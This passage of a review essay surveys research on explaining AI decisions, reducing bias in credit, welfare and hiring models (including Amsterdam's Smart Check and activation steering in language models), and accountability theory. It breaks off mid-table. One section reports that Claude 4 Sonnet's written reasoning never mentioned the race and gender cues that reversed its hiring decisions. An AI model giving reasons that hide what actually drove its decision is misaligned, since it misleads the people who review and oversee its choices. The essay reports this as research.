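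Wilson and colleagues gave no reasons for the recommendations, so their experiment tests human review rather than explanation. Its results undermine the assumption that a person who makes the final decision will filter out a model's bias. An explanation would make a difference only if it overcame people's deference to the model.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people to grant or refuse parole in three conditions: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of how biased the AI was and which inputs contributed. One measure was the gap between how often a participant refused parole to Black and to White candidates who did not go on to reoffend. It averaged 39.6 percentage points when participants worked alone, 19.8 with recommendations and 17.0 with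 the charts. Accuracy stayed at about 60%.

Chance could account for most of the fall in the gap. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and the researchers measured each person's gap without regard to its direction. In 8 decisions there are only two non-reoffenders of each race, so a single refusal can produce a gap of 50 points. Someone who decided without bias, by tossing a coin, would average 37.5 points over the 8 decisions, 27.3 over the 16 and 19.6 over the 32. However, Daish and colleagues report that they found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions in a simulation they ran beforehand. The charts also came from a random-number generator, so participants had no real model to judge correctly.

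### Trust without relevant information

People may also judge a system by whether they like the result. Deck and colleagues quote Shulner-Tal and others, who found that when a system gives a positive result, people may consider it fair under almost any style of explanation. This is some evidence that the outcome matters, though not that it matters more than the explanation. A lender that surveyed only approved borrowers could still overestimate how fair its applicants consider the system.

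Explanations with no content can have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea of the photocopier experiment to software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, and each was given real explanations, empty ones or none. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones, but with only about ten people per group, this evidence is only suggestive.

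*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger study with partly different results. It used software to teach chess tactics to online workers. Some saw useful explanations of the recommended moves, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Others saw only that a move was the most advantageous, and a third group saw no explanation. In later puzzles without help, people who had seen useful explanations did significantly better than those who had seen empty ones. Yet in a survey of 96 users, ratings of satisfaction and explanatory power did not differ significantly between the groups. Empty explanations therefore did not get significantly higher ratings than no explanation, but the ratings also did not show which explanations had helped people learn.

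True but irrelevant detail may be more dangerous than an empty sentence. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Its accuracy of 93.7% sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone will pass.

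The researchers showed each of 83 online participants eight of the model's predictions. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The information was correct but left out the fact that the model used only race and gender.

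The group given the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. The group given the least information rated racial fairness at 3.9 on average on a seven-point scale, while the other two groups each rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Twelve of the 28 people given the least information mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups, but nobody fully worked out the rule.

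Correll and colleagues deliberately left out measures of how much each input affected the model's output. A faithful feature attribution, or the one-line rule itself, would have revealed how the model worked. The experiment is evidence against selective disclosure rather than interpretability, but a firm that wants to look transparent could easily produce the same display.

### Online participants and invented cases

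Nearly all the participants in these experiments were online workers, not judges, recruiters or loan officers, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge of their own study. Professionals know more about the decision and may have to answer for it, but they also see many more cases and may stop reading explanations. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. No participant was refused a loan or parole, so the results are also weak evidence of how people judge a system that has just decided against them.

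The cases were artificial too. Wilson and colleagues used AI-written résumés, and Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, explains in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy. Most of the models explained to participants were simple and used a short table of inputs or a list of words. People may respond quite differently to explanations of a large language model's decisions. These experiments are better evidence that explanations can mislead people than of how often they do.

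### Denunciatory power

In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021), John-Mathews uses "denunciatory power" to mean an explanation's capacity to reveal that a decision was unfair, so that somebody can object. The bar exam display lacked this power, as does "This decision reflects your overall profile", while the sentence about Nolan's race has a great deal of it.

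John-Mathews examines developers' growing practice of testing several explanations on users and keeping the one that gets the fewest negative reactions. But an explanation that exposes unfair treatment ought to provoke negative reactions. John-Mathews shows experimentally that selection by user feedback tends to favour explanations with little denunciatory power. Interpretability tools can then become an obstacle to ethical AI, because they only appear to be sensitive to unfair treatment.

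This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the lender can truthfully tell a refused applicant either that their credit history is short or that their postcode counted against them. If the postcode explanation brings more complaints, a team trying to improve customer satisfaction will drop it, perhaps without asking whether the complaints were justified. The professor experiment shows how strong the temptation could be, since job-related highlights scored a full point higher for fairness than gendered ones, even though the decisions were identical.

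John-Mathews offers two remedies. Institutions or ethics committees could set standards for what an explanation must contain, so that users' reactions no longer decide it. Alternatively, developers could keep testing explanations on users but count denunciatory power as a merit. They would then need to test a model with a known fault, as in the bar exam experiment, and count how many users find the fault. They would also need to test a fair model, because otherwise an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything would get the top score.

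## Reducing bias in data, features and model internals

A lender that finds its model unfair can change the training data, the training objective, or the finished model's outputs. Explanations can help the lender decide what to change in each case, though it can make many of these changes without them.

### Changing the data, the objective or the outputs

At the data stage, the lender can weight some past records more heavily or remove inputs. Deck and colleagues describe methods that use LIME to decide when to remove inputs. If LIME shows that a model relies on protected attributes, these methods train a pool of new models with different inputs left out and combine their predictions.

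During training, the lender can have the program minimise this, instead of prediction error alone:

prediction error + λ × (average size of the SHAP values for group)

The number λ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up to reduce the model's reliance on group. Alternatively, the lender can add a fairness constraint to an inherently interpretable model. For a rule list, the program might reject every list whose false positive rates differ between groups by more than two percentage points, then pick the most accurate of the rest. This constraint applies to the model's decisions, whereas the SHAP penalty applies to the explanation, so a model that approves people by postcode could avoid the penalty.

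After training, the lender can change the approval threshold for one group without needing an explanation of the model. Explanations may still help once the model is running. Deck and colleagues mention a monitoring system whose designers say it can detect unfairness that develops over time, trace it to an input and correct it.

A model can also satisfy a fairness constraint without serving the constraint's purpose. Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology studied these methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she says there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, and that many may have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. A lender could equalise approval rates by finding creditworthy members of group B whom it had overlooked, by approving members of group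 B at random, or by turning away good borrowers in group A. All three policies could produce the same approval rates. If the model is a rule list, the lender can at least read the rules to see which policy it follows.

### How removing an input can fail

Removing a protected attribute leaves bias in place when other inputs act as proxies for it. It can also make the bias worse, because the same fact may mean different things in different groups.

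Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 50 from group B have short credit histories. In group A, 40 would default. In group B, where many people avoid borrowing for religious reasons, only 5 would. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 20%. A model that uses group as an input estimates the risk at 40% in group A and 10% in group B, so the lender approves everyone in group B. Without that input, the model estimates a 30% risk for everyone, because 45 of the 150 applicants would default. The lender then refuses everyone in group B, including the 45 who would have repaid. An auditor looking at feature attributions would record an improvement, because the weight on group has fallen to zero.

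Deck and colleagues give a real example from hate speech detection, where abusive language differs depending on the group it targets. A detector that accounts for these differences can be both more accurate and fairer. A method that removes group-specific patterns may leave the detector with the patterns that work for the majority.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam tried several of these remedies on Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications its staff should investigate. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) carries the June 2025 account by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Investigations can be harsh, since officials may demand bank records or visit an applicant's home. More than half of investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted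 to conduct fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate scores for the inputs, so people can see how much each contributed. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates persuaded it to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

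The training data were 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. City officials admitted the labels were open to subjective interpretation. The model could also learn any prejudice in the caseworkers' earlier decisions.

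To test for bias, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had staff re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
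| Of those who needed no investigation, share it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Of those it flagged, share who needed no investigation | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the first three measures, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and by the last, it was biased against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, the burden was also almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one, and 14% higher for men than for women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, with women and Dutch citizens wrongly flagged more often.

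The city then reweighted the training data. In an invented example, caseworkers labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. Reweighting counts each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, so both groups now have 50 such cases. The remaining Western applicants count as 0.83 each and the remaining non-Western applicants as 1.25. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so proxies for nationality are less useful to a model.

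This worked in the city's tests, where the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap on the last measure in the table grew, as expected from the mathematics of fairness. Full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse. The city had not checked for bias against parents, and the journalists found it later.

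In mid-2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The bias had now reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking the right cases. Some staff wanted another year to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

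Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess investigations to a threshold that was too low, which is unsurprising for a model trained on data where over half the cases deserved investigation. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it because there were so few applications.

Because the model was interpretable, the journalists could make up an applicant and see how the model would score them. But the city and the journalists found the biases by counting decisions in each group, and they could not tell from the formula why the bias had reversed. The reason depends partly on who applied that summer and how the 15 inputs were related to sex and nationality among those applicants, and no formula contains that information. Data protection law barred the city from handing over individual records. Lighthouse Reports'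 *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals.

The city had also listed Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, now marks the model as out of use, but still includes the city's finding from before the pilot that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

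Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the project was wrong from the start. He had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, for example, no better off. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

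### Telling a language model not to discriminate

A language model takes in ordinary text rather than a short list of features that could be pruned, and it picks up race and sex from the names, pronouns and colleges in that text. Few employers that use a language model could retrain it. The easiest remedy is to add an instruction not to discriminate.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias instructions work in hiring. They asked language models to screen candidates for an IT job and decide whether to interview each one. The résumés were real, but the researchers changed the names and pronouns to produce Black and White, male and female versions of each. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair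 hiring.

When the prompt contained little other information, the instructions seemed to work, and racial gaps in four open models stayed below two percentage points. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when these last three models had to write a short justification before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The bias was about as large after the researchers deleted the passages in Meta's text that praise diversity.

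The simple test may have been too easy to reveal much bias. The four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, which left little room for a gap between groups. With the added detail, Mistral Small accepted only 40%. Some of the bias may therefore have already existed in borderline cases, which the simple test hardly included. Either way, an employer who relied on the simple test would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

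Other researchers have also found that instructions don't reliably reduce bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in a Japanese hiring test even when told to disregard the candidate's name and gender. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. On average, these were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, yet most recommended lower pay for women. Neither appealing to diversity and fairness nor asking the models for reasons consistently reduced the bias, though asking for reasons made them reject more people of every gender.

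The direction of racial bias is less uniform than Karvonen and Marks found. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in a job advert led models to favour non-White candidates, while coded language about cultural fit led them to favour White candidates. A correction that pushed every decision towards White candidates would therefore reduce bias in some cases and increase it in others.

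### Editing the activations

Karvonen and Marks instead changed the network's activations while it read each résumé. At every layer, a network represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers called activations. To find how the network represents race, they gave it short invented scenarios, some about White people and some about Black people, and averaged the vectors for each group. The difference between the two averages points in a direction associated with race. Because some activations vary much more than others, they rescaled this difference, then set its length to one. They did the same for sex. The method doesn't require knowing what each activation means.

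Call the direction u and an activation vector v. The product v·u, known as the projection, measures how far v extends along u. The edit replaces v with a new vector:

v′ = v − (v·u)u + cu

The second term removes v's component along the race direction, and the third adds back a fixed amount c, which is the same for everyone. Karvonen and Marks set c at the midpoint between the projections of the two group averages. If the average for White people has a projection of 3 and the average for Black people has one of 1, then c is 2.

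Suppose two candidates submit the same résumé under different names. In a toy network with only two activations, where u is (1, 0), their vectors might be (3, 5) and (1, 5). The edit changes them as follows:

(3, 5) − 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 5)

(1, 5) − 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 5)

The edit changes the projections of 3 and 1 to 2 and leaves the other number, which might reflect work experience, at 5. The rest of the network now receives the same vector for both candidates, so it treats them alike. A real model's vectors have thousands of numbers, and race may also affect some that the edit does not change, so the researchers applied the edit at every layer and to every word or word fragment.

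Setting the projection to zero would be simpler and worked in two of the models, but it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from any value a network normally produces, whereas the midpoint lies between two typical values.

### Results and costs

The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. It also worked when the researchers replaced candidates' names with membership in a college's alumni network. Models had favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges differ in other ways, such as prestige, but directions computed from a separate set of invented scenarios reduced this bias, which is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college.

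The side effects varied between models. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic hiring test.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
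| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain the result for Gemma 3 12B. The largest racial gap in these tests was 11 points, and closing it by raising the lower group would lift the average by only 5.5 points. Closing an equally large gap between the sexes as well would bring the rise to 11 points, still less than the observed 13.5. So the edit also made this model more lenient in general. An employer would have to check whether it still picked the right people, because the experiment has no data on how well candidates would have done the job.

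The test covered only Black and White, male and female candidates, and its prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions of real hiring. The edit also requires access to the model's activations. An employer using a commercial model over the internet would not have this access, though the company that owns the model would.

Steering activations has also reduced other biases, but less completely. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested it on dialect bias in six models. Steering outperformed prompting and fine-tuning on every measure, but it reduced one of them by only 7% to 21%.

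### Written reasoning that hid the bias

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether a reader could have noticed the bias from the models' justifications. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any justification that mentioned race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns reversed the decision, but the model's reasoning never mentioned their influence.

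In one pair, the same résumé appeared under the names "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker". The model's output mentioned a military career and a dated format for both. It described Williams as worth interviewing for her experience despite the format, but Baker as possibly not in the top tier. Either argument would look reasonable on its own, so a recruiter would have to compare the two to discover the bias.

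The researchers also explored whether they could use a model's internals to predict later bias. Among models that looked fair in the simple test, those in which more race and gender features influenced the decision tended to show more bias later. The researchers had too few models and too many ways of analysing them to draw a firm conclusion, and could not reliably predict which instructions would fail.

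### Tracing hiring bias to alignment training

Editing activations can reduce a bias but doesn't explain its source. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, looked for the source in 29 language models. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications, across 177 occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's sex, race and whether they had a disability. Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms. Models that had undergone it selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

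The researchers then compared ten aligned models with their pre-alignment versions. Alignment made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large. The earlier versions had small biases partly because they chose nearly at random, with qualifications also having almost no effect. Alignment made the weights on qualifications three to five times as large. Relative to those weights, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew slightly, and the penalty for disability shrank.

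Wang and colleagues suggest that disabled candidates may have fared worst because of a shortage of alignment examples advocating equality for disabled people. In the safety portion of the alignment data for Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully public training data, such examples were 34% rarer than those for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. Inside the largest Olmo model, alignment had shifted the final layer's response to a disability label against hiring, and its responses to female and Black labels towards hiring. Developers could try adding more examples about disability, but Wang and colleagues did not retrain a model on different data. They have shown that alignment changes the bias, but not that the shortage of examples caused the bias against disabled candidates.

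Human bias is relevant to any decision to stop using such a model. In experiments that sent fictitious applications to real employers, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones, and disabled applicants received 41% fewer than others. The models favored Black applicants over White ones, and they disadvantaged disabled applicants much less than the employers did.

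### Biases that remain inside

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, examined three small open models for differences that do not show up in decisions. They computed a direction for expertise by averaging the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences by novices. They then measured each candidate's projection onto this direction in the same kind of hiring task that Karvonen and Marks used.

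Expertise scores differed between demographic groups even though hiring rates did not differ significantly. When the researchers pushed activations along the direction away from expertise, Llama 3 8B hired 41% of candidates instead of 95%, and Gemma 2 9B hired 53% instead of 78%. But the direction does not measure competence perfectly. In Llama, rejected candidates often scored higher than accepted ones, which suggests that other qualities determined who was hired.

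These differences, like the hidden racial signal that Tripathy and Buckmann found in mortgage decisions, may never harm anyone. But Fuentes and Mueller argue that unusual prompts or further training could cause them to affect a model's output. The hiring experiments with Meta's careers page make this more plausible, since models that had passed a simple test failed a more realistic one. Employers may therefore need to test models under more conditions, because they cannot yet tell from a model's internals which hidden differences will matter. Fuentes and Mueller do not propose a way to remove these differences.

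An edit can also make a model respond as if someone's gender had changed while its activations still reveal the original. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama 2 7B in which researchers pushed the model's activations from one gender towards the other, then trained new classifiers to guess the original gender from the changed activations. With standard steering methods, the classifiers succeeded 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 78% before any change. A new method that is not restricted to straight-line directions cut this to 63%, but it also made the activations less informative about a person's profession. These figures do not carry over to the edit to the midpoint, which is a different method.

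### Removing a stereotype and keeping the knowledge

Complete erasure would also cause problems, because a model sometimes needs to know about demographic groups. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether they could remove stereotypes without also removing this knowledge. They asked Gemma 2 9B to match names and professions to races and genders, though only the name tasks have broadly correct answers. They measured bias by how far the profession answers departed from an even split between groups.

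They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, then switched off up to 100 features per layer. They chose the features either by attribution, meaning how much each feature contributed to the answer, or by correlation, meaning how consistently it was active when a particular group came up.

Attribution worked better for race and gender. Switching off the features that mattered most for matching names to genders reduced gender bias in professions by 6.1%, and the model became slightly better at recognising names. The equivalent change for race reduced bias by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. In this model, stereotypes are therefore at least partly separate from the information about which names belong to which group. Most of the bias remained, however, and it did not fall for every profession. Racial bias fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors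 and carpenters.

The same method failed on education. When the researchers asked which degree each profession requires and switched off the features with the highest attribution, the gap between the model's answers and real employment statistics grew by 75.5%, and the model started to answer "Bachelor's" for almost every profession. Choosing features by correlation reduced the gap by about 31% but slightly increased racial bias. An edit that works for one attribute may not work for another, and developers have to test each edit for side effects on the other attributes.

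### When blindness is the wrong aim

The survey by Deck and colleagues quotes a suspicion that explanation methods can at best help to build "colourblind" models, which ignore a protected attribute even when they receive it. The edit by Karvonen and Marks largely fits this description, because it stops race and sex from making a difference to the decision. It is more thorough than deleting names, since it also covers race inferred from a college, but it does not aim to erase everything the model associates with race or gender.

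That is the right result for two identical résumés, but it does not help a candidate whose résumé is weaker because earlier employers discriminated. It would also be a mistake wherever the same fact means different things in different groups, as with the short credit histories of people who avoid borrowing.

Blindness to race might even increase bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. Alignment reduced the model's stated agreement with racial stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the model had to pair the words "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words, or with weapons and harmless objects, it put "black" with the negative item in 91.4% of pairings after alignment, up from 64.1% before. An unbiased model would do so about 50% of the time.

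To find out why, they examined the smaller Llama 3 8B. The aligned version mostly represented "black" and "white" in these word lists as colours, while the original represented them as possibly racial. The researchers suggest that a model's safeguards against stereotyping activate only when it detects that race is involved. To strengthen the aligned model's representation of race, they took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model processed the word lists. The biased share fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the intervention worked best in the early layers.

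It is less clear that the original pairings were racist. If the model reads "black" as a colour, it may link the word with revolvers because many revolvers are black, and with bad things because the word has negative senses in English. With names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's score was 38.5%, which is not a bias against Black people. The experiment supports the idea that safeguards depend on recognising race, but it is weak evidence that a race-blind hiring model would treat Black candidates worse.

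Disability is the clearest case against making models ignore protected attributes. Wang and colleagues point out that US law on race and sex centres on equal treatment, while the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations. An employer has to know about a disability to accommodate it. A screening model that ignored disability would treat a two-year employment gap for medical treatment like any other gap, and would have no basis for suggesting extra time on a test.

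## Accountability, and what explanation contributes to it

A lender can know that its model is biased and how to reduce the bias, yet do nothing. Accountability concerns whether anyone can make the lender answer for that inaction.

### An actor and a forum

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European institutions, but the definition also fits a lender that answers to a banking regulator or a court.

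Scholars have disagreed over whether accountability requires consequences. Some thought it enough for the actor to report, justify and debate. Bovens includes consequences because without them the actor is only supplying information. These consequences need not be formal penalties. In many countries an ombudsman has no power to punish anyone but still gets people redress, and bad publicity can end a career. The forum doesn't have to impose consequences either, as long as the actor knows that it could.

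Bovens complains that the word "accountability" has become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". It differs from transparency, responsibility and liability. A lender is transparent if it publishes its scoring table, but nobody in particular has to read the table or ask about it. An employee is responsible for the model if looking after it is their job, even if nobody ever checks. Liability is a legal duty to make good a harm. It can result from being held to account, and a court can sometimes impose it whatever the lender's reasons were. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A lender could have the virtue by being open and fair, even if it answered to no one, while the mechanism would apply to any lender under a strict regulator, including a dishonest one.

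The actor in this relationship is the lender, since nobody can fine or embarrass a model. The conduct at issue is what its staff did, such as which records they trained the model on, why they set the threshold at 20%, and whether they kept using the model after complaints came in. An explanation of the model's calculation is only part of the evidence about that conduct.

### From disclosure to better conduct

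People who expect interpretability to make organisations accountable usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. The lender gives a forum information about its model.
2. The forum understands the information.
3. The forum has the power to act on what it learns.
4. The lender therefore behaves better, because the forum corrects it or because it expects to be corrected.

Interpretability mainly supports the second premise. It also helps a little with the first, because a lender has to understand its model to describe it fully. But whether the lender gives any account depends on a law, a contract or public pressure.

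Even the second premise is weaker than it seems. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) draws on case studies of American and European policy to argue that explanation techniques can be too complex, too uncertain or too restricted for policymakers and the law to use. The two versions of SHAP illustrate the uncertainty, since one can give group membership no weight while the other gives it substantial weight for the same refused applicant. Because the result depends on a software setting, it is of little use to a regulator who has to prove a violation in court.

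The third premise has nothing to do with interpretability. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients understood Smart Check well enough to object to it, but the city piloted it anyway. The official who stopped the pilot used ordinary administrative authority.

The argument also requires the forum to have a standard to judge by, a premise that people tend to leave out. A regulator might understand every step of a points table and have full power to ban it, yet have no agreed way to decide whether a gap between groups is too large. The conclusion can fail even if all the premises hold, because a lender may improve only what the forum examines.

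### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

Suppose the regulator asks why the lender refused an applicant, and the lender replies that a short credit history raised the estimated risk above 20%. This explains the output but leaves open whether a short history is a good reason to refuse someone, and whether the lender should rely on this model at all.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that a brief post-hoc explanation is often enough for someone to assess whether a decision was justified. People explain their own decisions by citing a few beliefs and aims. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that swayed most members, and scans of the members' brains would not help. Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more of a neural network that does a person's job. The explanation must be short enough to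 understand and must predict the network's behaviour at least as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs.

Such an explanation lets a person who already knows the standards of the field judge whether the decision was a good one. Anyone who knows what a wolf is can reject a classification based on snow, but only someone who knows about prudent lending can say whether a short credit history was a good reason to refuse a loan. Zerilli mentions a system that links asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The likely reason is that doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, but a reviewer needs medical knowledge from outside the system to realise this. Sometimes even experts lack the knowledge they need, and a reviewer may then know exactly which pattern a model used and still be unable to tell whether it justified the decision.

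Babic and Cohen (2023) raise a more basic objection to post-hoc explanations in *Algorithmic Explainability*. They use the philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which led someone to act, and normative reasons, which would justify the act whether or not they influenced it. For example, a loan officer might refuse an applicant because of race, even though the applicant's low income would have been a legitimate ground for refusal.

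Babic and Cohen argue that LIME and SHAP work much like the court clerk in their example. A judge refuses parole to a prisoner, who asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that the missing diploma was the reason. The pattern fits those cases, but the clerk has no idea what moved the judge. Lawyers who wanted to challenge the judge might then waste their effort on diplomas.

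The disagreement with Zerilli is narrower than it seems, since the clerk's explanation would also fail Zerilli's test: it would not predict who gets parole the next day. How often LIME and similar methods pass that test is an open question. In a small example from Babic and Cohen, with invented data on 150 law school applicants, a straight line approximates a neural network's curved boundary between admission and rejection. The line and the curve almost coincide for applicants with average marks. But an applicant with a very high admission test score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires at least 3.4.

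LIME would fit a different line for that applicant, so two rejected applicants who compared their explanations could find that the school had given them incompatible rules. A regulator wants to know the school's policy, which has to hold for everyone, so explanations that are each accurate for only one case are of limited use to it.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that people are really interested in justification. On this view, a lender can cite any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score, even if the model's decision depended on something else. Babic and Cohen reply with a hypothetical judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences out of racism and cites their lack of remorse each time. Lack of remorse may be an acceptable ground, but the judge never uses it against White defendants, so the discrimination becomes visible only when cases are compared.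 They add that we tolerate this risk in judges because people often don't know their own motives. That excuse doesn't apply to an inherently interpretable model, because anyone can read the reasons for its decisions from the formula.

Babic and Cohen have since moved closer to Hadfield's position. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, still reject post-hoc explanations and favour interpretable models where feasible, but they now hold that people subject to automated decisions need a right to a justification rather than an explanation. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol without fully knowing how it works, because of the trials and institutions behind it. In one of their examples, a program ranks patients for kidney transplants and puts 50 White patients in their fifties, all in poor health, ahead of 50 healthier Black patients in their twenties. A patient ranked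 57th needs a moral argument for the ranking, which a description of the calculation does not supply.

This is closer to what Bovens's forum does, since the forum judges whether conduct was justified. But the model's actual reasons still matter. A lender could, like the racist judge, offer a respectable justification for every refusal. Babic and colleagues would also examine the distribution of outcomes, which should expose the discriminatory pattern, but a forum deciding whether the lender is to blame for that pattern will still ask what produced it.

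The lender must also justify its reliance on the model. The relevant evidence includes how often the model is wrong, who is harmed by its mistakes, and whether a simpler model would have done as well. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that fielding a system nobody can interpret, instead of one people can interpret and govern, is itself a design decision. The lender therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody can explain the model, because the regulator can ask it to justify choosing such a model.

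### Five kinds of evidence

Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, treat accountability as the ability to check an AI system's behaviour against what its makers promised. This is narrower than Bovens's definition, because it covers the forum's evidence and leaves out the forum and the consequences. They also leave it to the public and its representatives to decide what the promises should be. They group the methods into five kinds:

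| Method | What a regulator can learn | Main weakness | Must someone understand the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
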